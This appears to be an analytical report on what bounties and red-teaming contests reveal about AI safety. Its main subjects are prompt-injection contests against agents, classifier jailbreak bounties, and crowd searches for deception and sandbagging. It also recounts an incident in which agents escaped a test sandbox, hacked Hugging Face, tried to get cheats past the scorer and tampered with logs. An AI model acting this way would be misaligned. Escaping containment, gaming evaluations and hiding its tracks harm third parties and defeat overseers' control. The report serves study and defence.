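
### The chance that the next finding is new

Good-Turing estimation instead gives the probability that the next observation will be new. The estimate is the number of things seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. In the example with two teams, 30 of the 50 findings appear on only one list. If each finding counts as a separate observation, the next finding has about a 60% chance (30/50) of being new.

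The method applies only roughly here because it assumes that the findings are independent draws from one unchanging source. Bounties break that assumption because people have little reason to report a flaw they suspect is already known. This inflates the number of flaws that seem to have been found only once, which makes the estimate too high.

The method suits fuzzing better. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of automatically generated inputs into software to see whether it fails. *STADS* (2018) applies the estimate to the paths that inputs take through the code, so it works even if the fuzzer has caused no crashes. In one example, after twelve hours the chance that the next input would take a new path was 7 in a million, which is also an upper limit on the chance that it would expose a vulnerability. The fuzzer was then finding a new path about every 1.5 minutes. After another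 twelve hours, the expected wait was 15 minutes. Engineers can use such figures to decide whether to keep fuzzing.

An attacker can use a fuzzer to try millions of inputs, just as a tester can, so the low limit is less reassuring than it sounds. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the estimate holds if the attacker has similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer no more efficient than the tester's. It doesn't cover someone who reads the code and works out a damaging input, because that person isn't choosing inputs at random. Random inputs would have been very unlikely to reveal the trapdoor in the Swiss voting system, for example.

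### Three divided by the number of trials

Engineers can draw a firmer conclusion from a null result when they want to know how often something fails in ordinary use. If each trial fails independently with probability r, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, or about 1% after 300 trials. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

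The rule of three requires representative trials, meaning that they reproduce the conditions of real use in about the same proportions. Failed attacks in a contest don't qualify, because future attackers will avoid the methods that failed. Ordinary use can't replace attacks either. If Telegram's users had exchanged a billion messages without the nonces causing any trouble, the rule would have put the failure rate below three in a billion, even though the server could have read any Secret Chat.

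Even for failures without an attacker, testing takes impractically long when the target is strict enough. To support aviation's limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, engineers would need three billion hours without a catastrophic failure. One aircraft flying day and night would take about 342,000 years, and a fleet of 10,000 would take 34 years. A significant change to the software could make the earlier hours unrepresentative and force the engineers to start again.

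Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered whether redundancy could avoid this problem. Suppose two teams write separate versions of a program, and each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both versions would fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. Testing each version to that level takes about 300,000 hours, which is feasible with many copies running at once. But programmers can make the same mistakes in the same difficult parts of a program, so their versions' failures may not be independent. Butler and Finelli argue that testing for independence at the level needed would take as long as testing the whole system.

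Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayes' rule. Suppose an engineer starts with no useful information about the failure rate and then sees no failures in t hours. The chance of no failures in the next x hours is roughly t/(t + x). After 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 10,000 is about 50%, and the chance of a further million is about 1%. Tests of any practical length therefore cannot take an engineer from ignorance to confidence in a rate of one failure per billion hours, so anyone who ends up with that confidence must have had most of it before testing began.

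## What have contests found when people try to misuse frontier models?

Contests on frontier models usually produce at least one successful attack. In two large public contests on AI agents, participants got every model to break its rules, more than 70,000 times in all. Successful attacks have been much rarer against the filters that developers add to stop models from helping with chemical or biological weapons. Developers now run most tests of those filters by invitation and under secrecy agreements, and have published very little about the recent tests.

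### Two contests on AI agents

The company Gray Swan AI ran both agent contests on its website. The first lasted from 8 March to 6 April 2025, and its sponsors included the UK government's AI Security Institute and the developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools and a rule that contestants had to make the agent break. In one, an agent acting as a medical clerk had to keep other patients' records private. In another, a sales agent had to keep the price of insulin within a legal limit.

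The organisers released new scenarios in four weekly waves. Contestants could talk to an agent directly or use prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that the agent would read. They didn't know which of the 22 models they were attacking. An AI system quickly judged each claimed success, and anyone who disagreed could appeal to experts from British and American government institutes. The prizes rewarded total successes, speed and being the first to break a model.

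Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on the second contest, which lasted three weeks. It allowed only prompt injection and usually set a harder target, because the agent had to do something harmful and then give the user a final answer that did not reveal it. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. (The attacker asked for this concealment, so it is different from a model deceiving someone unprompted.)

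Most scenarios in the second contest had two judges, and an attack had to pass both. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI model graded the final answer from 0 to 10. Dziemian and colleagues chose the pass mark based on experience in earlier contests and did not tune it on this one.

| | March–April 2025 | Published in March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
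| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | About 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Both prize funds come to about $86 per participant, which is very little for days or weeks of work. Most people probably entered for practice, fun or reputation, or hoped to finish near the top.

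### What the success rates measure

Zou and colleagues give an overall success rate of 12.7%, but they divide successes by user sessions rather than attempts. Dividing by attempts gives about 3.4%, close to the 3.2% in the second contest. This doesn't show that agents failed to improve between the contests, because the models, scenarios and success tests were all different.

The second contest's rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Contestants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and then decide whether to submit the attempt for judging. They submitted 67,634 of the 271,588 attempts, and about 12.8% of the submitted ones succeeded. An attack that worked but wasn't submitted counts as a failure.

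In the first contest, prompt injection succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks made in direct conversation. An agent that reads email or web pages from strangers is therefore probably much easier to attack than one that deals only with its user.

The models also differed widely. In the second contest, the attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios used for this comparison and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. The comparison leaves out four scenarios from a pilot round.

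Even at an average success rate of 0.5%, about 140 independent attempts would give an attacker a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. But the chance of success depends heavily on what the agent is doing, and nobody broke Claude Opus 4.5 in the other 24 scenarios during the whole contest.

Anthropic proposed the second contest and commented on its design and on the paper, so it had some influence over a test in which its model did best. The organisers gave the models random aliases for each participant, so contestants are unlikely to have gone easier on one developer's models than another's.

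More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Dziemian and colleagues found a weak relationship between attack success rates and models' scores on a science exam, but with only 13 models, this could easily have been chance. Zou and colleagues reached much the same conclusion. Developers have since replaced the models used in both contests, and the success rates are a poor guide to how the replacements would perform. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks, 45% worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

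### Why the successes did not tail off

Dziemian and colleagues found that, for every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts until the contest ended. In bug bounties, by contrast, valid findings often become rarer over time.

Reuse probably explains much of this. Contestants could resubmit a successful attack with small changes, because the organisers removed only exact copies for the same model and scenario. One person submitted a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A bug bounty might well have paid for one and rejected the other 62 as repeats. For several models, successes began to rise faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because people had found an attack that worked and were reusing it.

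The 8,648 successes are therefore a count of working attacks, and the number of separate weaknesses behind them is unknown. The same is probably true of the 62,000 in the first contest. Counting attacks rather than weaknesses also explains why the prizes averaged less than $5 per success, while programmes on HackerOne paid an average of about $540 per valid report.

The straight line suggests that an attacker who keeps trying to compromise an agent will keep succeeding unless somebody notices and intervenes. But it doesn't show that the supply of new weaknesses is endless. To find that out, organisers would have to group similar attacks and count how often a new group appears, as the Good-Turing method does with paths through a program.

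### A few people and shared weaknesses

The 50 most active participants in the second contest, about 11% of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of the attempts and a similar share of the successes. If the same 50 people were behind both shares, their success rate per attempt was about average, and they did well mainly because they tried so often. A model's results therefore depend largely on how a few dozen people chose to spend their time.

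Attacks often worked on more than one model. Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks on the contest's 13 models and two others. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 were the most widely effective, succeeding between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model from Alibaba, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

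Zou and colleagues had seen the same pattern a year earlier. They also found that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. This is a problem for anyone relying on one AI model to check another, because the two may fail together, like Butler and Finelli's separately written programs.

Some of the overlap may come from the contestants, who could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next. An attack recorded against one model may therefore already have been adjusted to work on several. The sample of 44 is also small.

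The organisers judged each attack once, and many successful attacks failed when the researchers ran them again on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. OpenAI's public bounty for AI safety problems accepts reports of hijacked agents only if the behaviour recurs at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026).

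### How the contests differed from real attacks

Contestants in the second contest knew much more than most real attackers would. They could read the conversation before writing their attack, and they knew which action they had to make the agent take. A real attacker would usually have to discover or guess these things. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks.

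That claim is too strong because the rates average over everyone who took part, including beginners, and an expert with the same information might do considerably better. Contestants also had only one turn per attempt, so unlike some real attackers, they could not respond to what the agent did. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge the one-turn limit and say the rates should not be read as measures of security in actual use.

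The organisers also asked developers to switch off any extra filters that were on by default, so the results are for models without a layer of protection that many products have. Most models ran without extended reasoning, which many users would have had on.

Contestants also spread their effort unevenly, because they could choose which model and scenario to attack. They made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 19,600 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and success rates were not clearly higher against those with more. The ranking of the models is therefore more trustworthy than the rates. In the first contest, the organisers added OpenAI's o3 model near the end, after contestants had had weeks of practice, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have raised the success rate against it.

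Neither total reflects severity. A hidden email and a security hole inserted into a company's software each count as one success, although the second could do far more harm.

### Anthropic's two classifier tests

Anthropic has organised narrower tests, in which people try to get past classifiers, which are AI filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two. Contestants had to get the model to answer a fixed list of forbidden questions, and the main target was a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked for the whole list.

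| | Invited bounty | Public demo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prototype filters | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with filters, apparently a later version |
| Length | Two months | Seven days, 3–10 February 2025 |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Questions | Ten | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Reward for a universal jailbreak | Up to $15,000 | $20,000 for the first |
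| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

The demo began without a prize, but on 5 February Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days. Four participants, one of them a team of two, passed them in the last two days.

Anthropic decided that one of the four had used a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline because the method needed too much adjustment from question to question, and ruled that the other two had not met its definition. It then paid all four a total of $55,000, although it had promised only $30,000. The week of attacks therefore produced either four successes or one, depending on how success is defined.

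The bounty and the demo took a similar number of hours but ended differently, and they differed in too many ways to attribute the result to one cause. The demo had fewer questions, all on one subject. It was open to the public, and contestants learned almost immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough. The filters had probably changed too.

The change in the filters matters because Anthropic says the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical. A filter that blocked every message would survive any jailbreak contest, so the bounty's null result is limited evidence that a practical filter would hold up. Anthropic found that the later version refused 0.38 percentage points more of the harmless requests than the unprotected model did, a difference that could have been chance, and used 23.7% more computing power.

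Anthropic also tested the later version automatically with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. About 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. This is good evidence that the filters helped against known kinds of attack, but they didn't stop somebody in the demo from finding, within a week, a single method that worked for all eight questions.

The figure of 339 participants may leave out everyone who tried the first question and failed, because a chart in Anthropic's announcement shows 339 people passing it. If so, the figure makes the crowd look smaller and more successful than it was. The registration figures for the Swiss voting test have the opposite problem.

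The automated grader made mistakes, mostly by declining to grade an answer. This happened for about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all results. Anthropic also regraded the answers of the two people who had passed seven questions but not the eighth, so the errors probably didn't affect who won.

According to Anthropic, the demo was easier than a real attack. Participants had a grader to check whether their answers were right, whereas someone who wanted to build a weapon would have to test the instructions by following them. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged for the week, but in normal service it could investigate suspicious users and update its defences.

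But other differences favor real attackers. They may need only one or two dangerous answers rather than eight, can keep working for longer than a week, and have no reason to report a success.

### Anthropic's later versions and bounties

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) invited experienced testers to attack an unreleased update to the filters, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. The bounty ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet until 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4. In the announcement, Anthropic mentions that the first bounty ended but not what anyone found.

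Anthropic reports that testers of its next generation of filters, Constitutional Classifiers++, spent over 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts, and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. The new filters refuse only 0.05% of harmless requests and add about 1% to computing costs, so this time the result applies to a system that is practical to use.

Those 1,700 hours are less than half the time spent on the demo, in which nobody passed every question until the sixth day. Better filters, a shorter search, or both could explain why nobody found a universal jailbreak this time. Anthropic's announcement doesn't say how many people took part or what they were paid, which would help in judging how likely they were to find one.

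By March 2026 Anthropic was running a permanent bounty through HackerOne that paid up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted applicants receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a protected model. Anthropic alone decides how much an answer reveals, and it pays on a sliding scale. Participants may say they are in the programme, but they need permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed.

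The top reward has risen from $15,000 to $35,000. Schechter's idea of using a rising price to measure security doesn't work here, because outsiders can see the reward but not the claims for it.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run similar bounties on its own models. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) was open to applicants with experience in AI red-teaming, security or chemical and biological risk, and OpenAI also invited testers it already trusted.

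OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions from a new conversation without triggering the company's moderation system. It also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several different prompts, a useful addition because a real attacker can use more than one.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of the coding tool Codex. It reduced the number of questions to five and no longer listed the $10,000 prize, though OpenAI could still make smaller awards for partial success.

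| Model | Testing | Questions | Reward for a universal jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | From September 2025 | Ten | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | April to July 2026 | Five | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July |
| GPT-5.6 | From July 2026 | Not stated | $50,000 |

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward. The announcement gives no reason for the increase. Perhaps nobody had claimed the smaller prize, or perhaps OpenAI wanted to attract better testers, as Google seems to have done by raising its rewards.

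OpenAI's general bug bounty offers considerably more for ordinary security flaws, now paying up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Developers sometimes have to compete with brokers for conventional flaws, and the work involved may be different, so the higher payout doesn't necessarily mean that the company considers a biology jailbreak less serious.

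Help Net Security reports that OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty and directs interested researchers to its private campaigns. Someone who discovers a universal biology jailbreak without having joined a private campaign may therefore have no clear way to earn a reward for it.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published the results of these invited biology bounties. Searches up to December 2026 found no figures for participants, hours, claims or payments for any of OpenAI's bounties or those Anthropic has run since May 2025. Outsiders can't tell whether an OpenAI reward is unclaimed or has been paid several times.

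OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra says that the model, which OpenAI trained with new techniques, resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and cites internal and external jailbreak testing as part of the evidence. OpenAI also checks Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, so earlier testers evidently found some, but it is unclear whether any of them came from the bounty.

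Keeping the attacks secret is easy to defend, since a working method could help someone obtain dangerous information. But OpenAI's agreement covers all findings and communications, as well as the prompts and the model's answers. Publishing the number of testers, their hours and the number of valid claims would help an attacker very little. Anthropic published such totals for its first bounty and its demo.

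### Human contestants and automated attackers

A program can attack a model thousands of times, so developers may wonder whether they still need human testers. The most direct comparison of the two comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The inventors of most of those defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Automated attacks tailored to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

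They also held a contest for over 500 people. The top seven shared $14,600, and each challenge carried a further $200 for the shortest successful attack. The human contestants and one of the automated attackers faced the same 29 scenarios:

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
| --- | --- |
| A fixed set of older attacks | 0% |
| Automated search, up to 800 tries per scenario | 69% |
| Best individual who tried all 29 | 75% |
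| All human contestants together | 100% |

Hundreds of people contributed to the human total, while the program had only one run at each scenario. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have improved the program's score. Individual contestants' results were much closer to the program's. The best contestant beat it by about two scenarios, and the other two people who tried all 29 did worse than it did. These contestants' scores are hard to compare with a fixed number of automated tries because they could put more effort into some scenarios than others.

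Success rates per attempt are an even poorer basis for comparison. An open contest attracts beginners and people who send the same thing repeatedly, and their failures lower the human average. In one of the contest's odd results, contestants attacking Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 28.8% of attempts at a challenge without any defence, and in 43.7% when the organisers added one. The defence might have made the model easier to misuse, but it seems at least as likely that the two sets of attempts came from different people or from people with different amounts of practice.

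Automated attackers learn to raise their score, which can make their results misleading. In one case, the program found a way to score highly without showing anything useful about the defence, so Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand. The human contest also used automatic scoring, but participants could appeal errors to human judges.

People and programs can also work together. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 successful attacks from the first agent contest and replayed them automatically on 19 models. Most of the models, including two that had not been in the contest, failed in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries. A developer can use such a collection to check a new model with little effort, although it becomes less useful as developers train their models to resist its attacks.

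The comparison by Nasr and colleagues dates from 2025, and automated attackers have probably improved since. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that intensive automated red-teaming had found universal jailbreaks, which it used to strengthen the safeguards on GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 was the first model for which it offered outsiders a $50,000 bounty from the start. Without results from the bounty, nobody outside the company can say whether the invited experts found anything the automated attackers had missed.

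## Can a crowd find misbehaviour that no attacker asked for?

Crowds have found some unprompted misbehaviour, but most of it has been ordinary mistakes, such as a model inventing laws. In 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 for new problems in one of its models, including deception and cheating, but at least two of the ten winning teams won with attacks instead. No contest found the worst publicly known case, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Hugging Face was the first to notice.

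### Showing a tendency

Someone testing for misuse needs only one success, because a jailbreak that works once proves that the model can be jailbroken. Showing that a model tends to deceive its users takes much more than one false answer. The tester has to show that the behaviour recurs, that nothing in the conversation pushed the model towards it, and that the model wasn't just ignorant of the truth, since models give many false answers without any sign of a motive.

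Measuring how often a failure recurs takes a lot of data. Suppose a developer says a model refuses 95% of toxic questions, and a tester suspects the real figure is 90%. With 20 questions, the tester would need about four failures to cast doubt on the developer's figure. A model that fails 10% of the time produces four or more failures in only about 13% of such tests. With 300 questions, 23 failures would be enough, and the same model would produce at least that many about 93% of the time.

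Rare misbehaviour is even harder to find. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 3,000 runs to be reasonably sure of seeing misbehaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs. A product that handles a million tasks a day would produce about 1,000 cases a day at that rate.

A crowd also produces false alarms. If 20 people each test a different topic and each accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one reports a problem that doesn't exist. An organiser therefore has to repeat the tests with new questions before paying, whereas a jailbreak usually needs much less checking.

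Testers also need a fair comparison. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) describes an experiment that gave gpt-oss-20b, the model in OpenAI's contest, the same tasks worded in two ways. One version looked like an exam, with marking criteria, a cautious tone and a request to show the working. The other looked like real use and asked only for the answer. The tasks, software and random seeds stayed the same, which isolates the effect of the wording, but the wording differed in several ways at once. A model that behaves differently in the exam version may be following the request to show its working, without having recognised a test.

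### OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b challenge

The most direct attempt to have a crowd look for unprompted misbehaviour began on 5 August 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b. Anyone could download the model and run it on a good laptop, so contestants could repeat an experiment thousands of times and examine the model's internal workings. However, it was much smaller than the frontier models of the time.

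According to Infosecurity Magazine (2025), the topics included reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a good score), deception, sabotage and hidden motivations. Sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) isn't on the magazine's list, but the jury later praised an entry about it. Each team had three weeks to find problems and could report up to five. Turkmenportal's *OpenAI announced 500 000 USD vulnerability search competition* (2025) reported that the prize fund would be split equally between ten teams.

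More than 5,900 people took part and more than 600 teams submitted an entry, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). Teams could have at most five members, so roughly half or more of the participants must have submitted nothing. The fund came to about $85 per participant, almost the same as in the two contests on AI agents, and about $830 per entry. At the rate Schneier assumed for a cryptanalyst, $830 would buy less than seven hours of work.

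Two of the ten winners are easy to classify, and both found ways to provoke the model into misbehaving. Charles Ye and Jasmine C. found an attack that made it break its rules and give restricted information. According to Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, their method also worked on OpenAI's o4-mini. The company Holistic AI (2025) won $50,000 with University College London for attacks on agents built from the model. One attack succeeded 67% of the time against an agent but never against the model on its own. That figure comes from a press release by the company, which sells tools for overseeing AI systems. The accompanying paper is *Mind the Gap* (2025).

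Most of the other entrants who published their work had also looked for attacks. A team led by Shuo Chen, which finished in the top 20, studied ways around the model's safeguards. Ready Tensor's *Deception and Emergent Harm* lists deception as a finding, but the model deceived "when prompted". *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (2025) reports attacks alongside a fault that needed no attacker, in which the model's reasoning often got stuck in a loop.

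| Entry | Result | Main findings | Did somebody have to provoke the model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ye and C. | Winner | A way to make the model set aside its rules | Yes |
| Holistic AI and University College London | Winner | Attacks that worked only on agents | Yes |
| Chen's team | Top 20 | Ways around the safeguards | Yes |
| Durner | Honourable mention | Ways around the safeguards, leaks of supplied documents, apparent sandbagging | In part |
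| *Quant Fever* | Not stated | Reasoning loops and several attacks | In part |
| Ready Tensor | Not stated | Help with deception and other harmful requests | Yes |

Two winners are too few to show what all ten were like, and the other teams are in the table only because they publicised their work. But even a contest that listed deception and hidden motivations among its topics attracted many ordinary attacks.

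The judging may have encouraged this. The criteria included severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility, and a contestant can usually make a provoked failure look severe and repeat it on demand. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, notes that the prize was for problems nobody had identified before. A contestant would therefore have gained little by properly measuring a suspected tendency, although such measurement is much of the work needed to establish that the tendency exists. The timetable gave the judges 16 days for more than 600 entries, each with up to five problems, so they can't have rerun many of the experiments at length.

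Even the novelty of a winning entry is now in dispute. OpenAI has since built GPT-Red, an AI model that automatically attacks other models, and presented one of its attacks as new. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that a team from the contest then came forward with a very similar one. OpenAI replied that GPT-Red had found its version before the team first described theirs publicly, and added an acknowledgement of the team's work to its paper. If OpenAI is right, it paid for a near-duplicate, but outsiders can't check when a private tool made a discovery.

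### The wrong baseline

Nils Durner received an honourable mention in the OpenAI challenge, and the jury singled out his work on sandbagging in tests. He later found a mistake in a different experiment in his entry, which tested whether the model would reveal material from documents that an operator had supplied. He had compared his results with the wrong baseline, which reversed the sign of the change he reported.

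For example, suppose a model leaked the material in 10% of conversations before a change to the prompt and in 20% after it. The change made the leak worse, but a tester who mistakenly used a baseline of 30% would conclude that it helped. Both percentages would look plausible to a reader of the entry, who would have to rerun the baseline to notice the mistake. The jury honoured the actual entry with the mistake in it.

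Durner corrected the chart himself and planned to release his prompts, code and random seeds so that others could repeat the work. He reports that his results varied widely between the companies hosting the model and between individual runs. Statistical tests led him to discard some findings that had looked convincing. He concludes that it is hard to say anything definite about gpt-oss.

His candour makes him more credible than most entrants, but it also raises the question of how many other entries contain similar errors. Claims of sandbagging are especially easy to get wrong because the tester has to show that the model can do the task, that it does worse when it has reason to think it is being tested, and that nothing else about the test, such as the hosting company's settings, explains the drop.

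### Proving the model card wrong

A year earlier, in August 2024, the AI Village, a group that runs events at DEF CON, had used a stricter test of success. It invited people to find flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo came with a model card, in which its developers described what it should do and where it fell short. To earn a bounty, contestants had to show that the card was wrong or incomplete.

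The organisers' paper, *To Err Is AI* by McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), reports 495 participants. A panel from OLMo's safety programme decided on bounties and documentation changes, so the developer was again the judge.

The winner of the prize for the best single submission, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recalls first earning a bounty for a jailbreak. On the second day, the organisers added a higher tier for substantial flaws backed by hundreds of samples. After talking with one of the organisers, the researcher understood that the aim was "to approach the model card adversarially".

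The card did not say whether OLMo was suitable for legal advice. The researcher first asked the model to agree with common misunderstandings of the law. This worked, but the researcher had to read every answer closely to decide whether the model had gone wrong. The researcher then asked for summaries of laws that didn't exist. OLMo readily described an invented Nevada bill on AI and food hygiene, complete with a bill number. These answers were easy to grade, because any summary of a law that doesn't exist must be false.

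The first report listed eight such prompts and the success rate of each. The judges asked for twenty, so the researcher wrote twelve more. As a result, the developers added a warning to the model card that OLMo may give professional advice by accident and is no substitute for a qualified professional.

I would count this as mild unprompted misbehaviour. The questions contained a false premise, but a lawyer who misremembered a bill's name could have asked them in good faith. Nothing suggests that the model aimed to mislead the user, so this was not deception. The twenty prompts were also variations on one idea, so they show that OLMo invents answers about imaginary laws, but not how often it is wrong about real ones.

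The researcher had doubts about the statistics too. If a model refuses 95% of toxic questions overall but only 90% of those about left-handed people, it isn't obvious that the card needs changing. Contestants can keep dividing the questions into smaller groups until one looks bad, and some will look bad by chance.

### When larger models did worse

An earlier contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022, looked for failures without using attackers. Language models usually improve as they get larger, but the organisers offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger models do worse. Entrants sent in sets of questions, and the organisers ran them on models of different sizes, including some the entrants had not been able to try.

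*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie and colleagues, 2023) reports that eleven entries won third prizes and none won a first or second prize. In one winning task, the prompt redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit. Larger models were more likely to ignore the new definition and answer 3.

This success test is much less open to argument than most. The organisers plot accuracy against model size and check whether accuracy falls as models get larger. Because they test many sizes on the same questions, a single lucky or unlucky result matters less.

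Most of the findings did not hold for larger models, however. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, gave the eleven tasks to models trained with up to five times as much computing power. Performance kept falling on only four tasks. On six, it fell at first and then rose again in the largest models. The contest's results were accurate for the models its organisers tested, but the trend predicted the performance of later models poorly. Unlike software flaws, which remain until somebody repairs them, these failures disappeared partly because the models grew. Presumably a larger model can also develop a tendency that no smaller one had.

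### Searching for an objective somebody planted

In a contest on an ordinary model, nobody knows whether there is any hidden misbehaviour to find. Anthropic got round this in 2025 by planting some, much as DARPA planted flaws in its AI Cyber Challenge. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe the experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. (Samuel Marks, the first author, later spoke at the workshop that closed the gpt-oss-20b challenge.)

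Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. The researchers taught their model about a set of quirks that reward models supposedly have, such as liking chocolate in recipes, and trained it to exploit them whether or not this helped the user. They also trained it not to admit this. Four teams that didn't know the model's objective then had three days to work out what was wrong with it.

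| | Three teams | One team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could talk to the model | Yes | Yes |
| Could examine its internal workings | Yes | No |
| Could search its training data | Yes | No |
| Found the objective | All three | No |

The team that failed had about the same access as an ordinary customer, and most outside testers of frontier models have no more. But one failure is weak evidence, and that team lacked two things, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The training data probably made the search easier than it would be in practice, because it contained documents describing the quirks. If a model picked up a bad objective by accident, nobody would have written documents about it.

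Contestants in the gpt-oss-20b challenge were somewhere in between. They could examine the model's internal workings but did not have its training data.

More access does not guarantee success either. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one group of researchers trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed. A second group could not reliably identify those models, even when it could look inside them. If a model imitates a weaker one well, testers have very little evidence that it is underperforming, and contestants who see only its answers may have none.

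### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of real software vulnerabilities that a model has to exploit. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and restricted their internet access. iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face* reports that the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in software meant to contain them. They then broke into Hugging Face, which many developers use to share models and data, and took solutions to the test from its database.

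OpenAI had asked the agents to attack the software in the test, but nobody had asked them to leave the test environment, attack another company or cheat.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face's staff had trouble investigating the attack because the commercial AI model they first used had filters against misuse, which kept it from analysing the malicious code. They switched to an open-weight Chinese model that they could run themselves.

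In July OpenAI explained the attack as an attempt to get the answers, saying the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym (SC Media, *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*). Two investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives a stranger account.

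About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents had worked out a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. The investigators think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and secondarily to get the answers.

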